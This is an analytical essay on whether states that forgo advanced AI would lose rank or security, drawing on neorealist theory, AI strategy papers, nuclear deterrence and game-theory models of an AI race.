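The ratio stays constant as long as L and d do. If progress speeds up, the ratio grows even though the follower is no further behind in time. It also grows if the abstainer stands still, because its lag then lengthens by a year every year. If the abstainer stood still for ten years, the leader would be nearly six times as capable in the slow case. In the fast case the ratio would be about a million, which is too large to describe anything a general could use.

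Even the smaller ratios say little about who would win a war. Suppose an army's strength depends on AI and on everything else it has, such as soldiers, ships and ammunition:

strength = AI^0.2 × everything else^0.8

A sixteenfold lead in AI would then make an otherwise equal army about 1.7 times as strong. The exponents are invented, and AI's should be larger if AI could do the work of soldiers and factories. If the two exponents were swapped, the same lead would make the army about nine times as strong.

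A stronger state does not always get its way, either. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, almost the same ratio as in the fast version of the example. The United States is also far stronger in conventional weapons. Yet it has limited leverage over Russia, which can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome between nuclear powers depends less on who has more resources than on who will accept more risk.

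### The case for severe punishment

People who expect severe punishment are usually thinking of AI much more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the best people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence would far surpass them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world.

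Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect such a lead to come from AI that does AI research. Thousands of copies of a system as good as the best human researchers could work day and night, and might make a decade of progress in a year. A small head start would then become a large lead. A state six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 32 times as capable if progress is ten times faster.

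Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of dominance. In the first, the leader could win any contest below the nuclear level, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the second, a "strategic monopoly", the leader could neutralise those weapons too. A state that forgoes advanced AI would face coercion in the first case and might lose control of its foreign policy in the second. Losing that control amounts to state death, even if nobody annexes the state.

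*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would act before one state gained a monopoly on advanced AI. A government that feared such a monopoly could sabotage the leader's project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the paper is right, the leader would be in danger before the abstainer, much as Iran came under attack while it was approaching a nuclear bomb. An abstainer with skilled hackers and long-range missiles would have a substitute for advanced AI, provided it found out in time what its rival was building.

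Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a way to reach dominance without attacking anyone. If AI and robots could do all the work in an economy, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth would keep speeding up. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

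Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the pace. Growth here is proportional to size, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the world, with 40%, grows by 2%. The bloc has 69% of the total after twenty years, 86% after thirty and 98% after thirty-three. (A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.)

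A state that forgoes advanced AI and ends up on the losing side would keep its territory and might even get richer, but it would have almost no influence. The norm against conquest would not protect it from this extreme loss of rank, because no state would have conquered it.

The mechanism works only under demanding conditions. A country that produces less than half of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise this to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The leaders would also have to stop everyone else from copying them, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would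 then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It adds that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim energy and materials in space, though that forecast is even harder to check.

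The objection about copying applies mostly to countries that use foreign AI. A country that banned AI altogether would have no factories full of AI-designed robots and could fall behind the followers as well as the leader.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that if one state did gain a decisive advantage, it could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Waltz's theory would then no longer apply, and centuries of evidence about competition between states would be a poor guide to how the winner would treat the others, whether or not they had adopted AI.

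### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed state that forgoes advanced AI may lose rank, but whether it also loses its independence depends mainly on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could prevent retaliation in three ways: destroying all the state's weapons before launch, cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or shooting down any missiles that survived.

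Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works in seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the submarines' owners could use decoys and jamming to confuse it. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

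A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to destroy every weapon. Suppose a state has 8 submarines at sea and 100 missile launchers on trucks, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 34% chance of destroying them all. They may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find others. That raises the chance of complete success, but it also means that one flaw in the method could let many weapons survive.

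Missile defence has been hardly more promising. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. He considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. An attacker can't test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed.

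Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has kept such attacks out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. But if AI cuts the leader's price for an interceptor to $100,000, the leader can build interceptors faster than its rival can afford missiles. The leader could also deploy enough radar satellites to detect submarine wakes across the oceans. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

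The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as evidence don't by themselves support a tenfold fall in costs. Research and administration make up between 49% and 69% of the companies' spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of this is skilled mental work too, and that AI would save even more on military equipment, which needs extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. He may be right, but the argument then depends on savings in factories and at suppliers as well as in engineering.

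How long each side needs matters as much as cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that strategic defences generally take a very long time to modify, so a defender might fail to keep up if AI greatly sped up science. But the attacker also has large projects to finish. Its rivals would see thousands of radar satellites and interceptors going into orbit, and could build more warheads and decoys before the system was complete. Winter-Levy adds that a defender often doesn't need the most advanced technology to protect its weapons. That matters for a state that forgoes advanced AI, although such a state would be at a disadvantage in defending its computer networks against AI.

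A nuclear-armed state that forgoes advanced AI would therefore probably keep its deterrent for years, though doing so would become more expensive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure of this if AI progress suddenly became too fast for rivals to respond. A rival might also be able to coerce the state without being capable of a perfect first strike. Some American strategists think it matters greatly whether their country would lose two cities or twenty, and a leader who agreed might take more risks against a weakened opponent.

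Fear of a first strike could do harm even if the deterrent still worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures, but they warn that states with this fear might be quick to shoot in a crisis. A state that forgoes advanced AI might give junior officers the authority to launch missiles in case it lost contact with them. That would make an accident more likely.

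### The case for milder effects

A state that forgoes advanced AI may be punished only mildly even if AI is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they expect to be slow. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still spend years in clinical trials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that wide use of AI would lag behind its invention, by decades in areas where mistakes endanger lives. Much military work falls into that category, though a government that feels threatened may accept more mistakes.

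Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity supports two predictions about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a weapon. If the useful military versions closely resemble commercial ones, they should spread quickly, and the first country to adopt them will gain little. If they require secret research or computing power that few can afford, early adopters will keep their advantage and waiting will hurt latecomers more. Training a model takes expensive hardware, but the finished model is software, and anyone who obtains it can run it for much less.

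So far the first answer has fitted commercial AI better, because American companies can download capable Chinese models and Chinese developers learn from American ones. Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a state that gave up training its own models could still get most of what it needed, at least while its suppliers were willing to provide it.

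*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A fifteen-step lead in AI might be decisive where a one-step lead is not, but a large lead could be hard to keep because spies can steal models. On a five-level scale of computer security, the leading companies reach only about level two or three. The paper also cites Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, which take time to manufacture.

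Ding's broader theory also suggests that a state without advanced AI would fall only a little behind in the early years, because the country that invents the best AI gains little until its ordinary firms can use it. But slow adoption also hurts the abstaining state later. If every country needs ten years to reorganise its army and industry around AI, a state that begins ten years late can't make up the time by downloading a model. In the lag formula, slow adoption raises both d and L, and if both quadruple, the gap doesn't change.

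The milder forecast is weakest if AI can do the adapting as well as the inventing. Horowitz wrote about systems built for particular tasks and left out AGI. Kapoor and his co-authors take self-improving AI seriously, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests as the systems improve, which matters because this part of their view could go out of date fastest.

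### Three kinds of state

A great power has no protector and faces the strongest rivals, so neorealists would mainly expect it not to forgo AI for long. If the United States or China did forgo it, that state would first lose rank. Its rival would find more targets and plan faster, and might also grow faster economically. The rival might then press harder in disputes not worth a nuclear war, such as one over a shipping lane. At that point we should expect the abstainer to adopt AI. Conquest would be very unlikely unless the rival could overcome the abstainer's nuclear deterrent. The United States gave up biological weapons without losing rank, but nuclear weapons would make up for less of what a state lost by forgoing AI, because AI has far more uses.

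A protected middle power, such as Canada or the Netherlands, can rely on an ally's AI as it already relies on the ally's nuclear weapons. It would probably lose influence within the alliance, and its protector might demand that it adopt compatible systems. The ally could also coerce it over trade or data. Horowitz notes that wealthy countries with small populations have a particular reason to want military AI, since it can replace soldiers they struggle to recruit. A country that refused it would give up a partial solution to that shortage. A protected middle power should find it fairly easy to adopt AI late, as long as it has kept engineers who can use what it buys.

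Forgoing advanced AI is more dangerous for a middle power if its protector leaves. With a hostile neighbour, no nuclear weapons and no ally, it is in more danger than a great power that makes the same choice, and might lose territory before it could catch up.

Forgoing advanced AI would make almost no difference to the security of a micro-state like Nauru, which relies on Australia for its defence. Nauru might miss out on cheaper medical advice or translation, but neorealists have no reason to predict punishment.

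| State | If AI spreads easily or has modest military effects | If the leader's advantage grows fast and others can't copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Great power with nuclear weapons | Slow loss of rank, then late emulation | Steep loss of rank and coercion, with state death possible only if its deterrent fails |
| Protected middle power | Small loss of influence and late adoption through purchases | Heavy dependence on its protector, and coercion if the protector leaves |
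| Micro-state | Little effect | Little effect from its own choice, although a dominant state could set terms for everyone |

These predictions apply to a state that forgoes advanced AI while others keep developing it. If all the leading states held back together, no state would have an advantage to exploit, so the argument would predict no punishment.

### Holding back alone or together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model two rival states that each choose whether to race, which means trying above all to build AGI first. The payoffs represent how good each outcome is for a state. They start with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept, then lower the payoff for a race between both sides because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because it may not bring dominance.

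| This state's choice | Supporters' payoffs: rival holds back | Supporters' payoffs: rival races | Revised payoffs: rival holds back | Revised payoffs: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With the supporters' payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing no longer dominates with the revised payoffs, but it is still better if the rival races and at least as good if the rival doesn't. The revision alone therefore gives a state no reason to hold back.

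Their case depends on the further claim that one state's choice affects the other's. Let r be the chance that the rival races if we race, and h the chance that it races if we hold back. With the revised payoffs, the average results are:

- racing: 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r
- holding back: 3(1 − h) = 3 − 3h

Holding back is better when h is less than two thirds of r. If the rival is 90% likely to race when we race, holding back has to reduce that chance to below 60% to be the better choice. Even with the supporters' payoffs, holding back is better if it reduces the chance to below about 27%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the particular numbers, but the calculation shows that the two sides should be arguing about how much our restraint would reduce the rival's chance of racing.

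Unilateral restraint may not have such a large effect. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet scientists who didn't believe him kept working on their own. An agreement could do more, because each side's restraint would depend on the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, and they put more trust in the threat of sabotage. Armed forces want some of the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

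Pimpale also objects that the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that helps only the trailing state. This is convincing if the only issue is who wins, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with people losing control of AI altogether, which would harm the leader as much as anyone. A leader that took this danger seriously would have its own reason to sign, though it would still need a way to check that others complied.

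### Can the argument justify racing?

OpenAI has argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would hurt American prospects in the race with China. This turns a prediction about states into advice, which Waltz warned against. He held that the results a theorist observes in a system are not rules its members have to follow. If an economist finds that the shops that survive on a busy street stay open late, it doesn't follow that a particular shop should, since its owner may have few evening customers or may prefer free evenings to a larger income.

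To decide whether to act on the prediction, a government needs to know how likely the punishment is in its own case, what it would have to give up to avoid it, and how much it values rank compared with safety or money. Neorealists can help only with estimating the likelihood.

The argument also supports staying close enough to the leader to copy what works, which is a much weaker conclusion than that states should race. States that copied the Prussian staff some years later generally survived, and so did navies that built battleships after Britain. The case for sacrificing safety to be first also requires the claim that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, which comes from forecasts about AI and not from Waltz. A government that sought dominance through AI would also be ignoring Waltz's warning about having too much power, and its rivals might respond with sabotage, as Hendrycks forecasts.

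Racing can also create the dangers it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also much less useful to a government that feels unable to stop. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems and can use those systems in their work. But even with better AI, legislatures would need time to pass laws, and two suspicious governments would need time to reach an agreement that kept the side losing the race from starting a preventive war.

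A government would have a stronger case for racing if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that situation and consider such certainty unrealistic. Rendall and his co-authors wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Beijing wants to lead in AI, but planning to use AI throughout the economy is different from planning to reach superintelligence first. American officials who confuse the two could provoke China into the race they fear.

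### What would count against each view

The severe forecast would look weaker if AI systems took over most AI research and the leading countries still stayed within a few months of each other in what their armies and firms could do. It would also look weaker if interceptors remained much more expensive than missiles into the late 2030s, or if leaders in AI could win no more concessions from nuclear-armed rivals than before. Forethought's version would fail if a country or bloc produced more than half of world output and others still caught up despite its efforts to stop them copying.

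The mild forecast would look wrong if a lead of months grew into years even though rivals had stolen or distilled the leader's models. The expectation of slow adoption would be wrong if armies reorganised around a new AI system within a year, or if an economy that used AI heavily grew several times as fast as similar ones. If AI agents began to produce open-ended research that experts regularly accepted, Kapoor and his co-authors would lose one of their main reasons for doubting forecasts of explosive progress.

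Some evidence will be ambiguous. If China spread out its missile launchers and built many more warheads in response to American AI, this would show that its leaders feared for their deterrent, but not that the deterrent had failed.

Waltz's basic claim needs a harder test. This would require a capable, exposed state with no protector or substitute weapon to forgo both developing and using advanced AI, perhaps for ten years if progress is fast and for several decades if it is slow. If the state kept its rank and its freedom to make policy, the claim would have failed in the case where it should hold most strongly.
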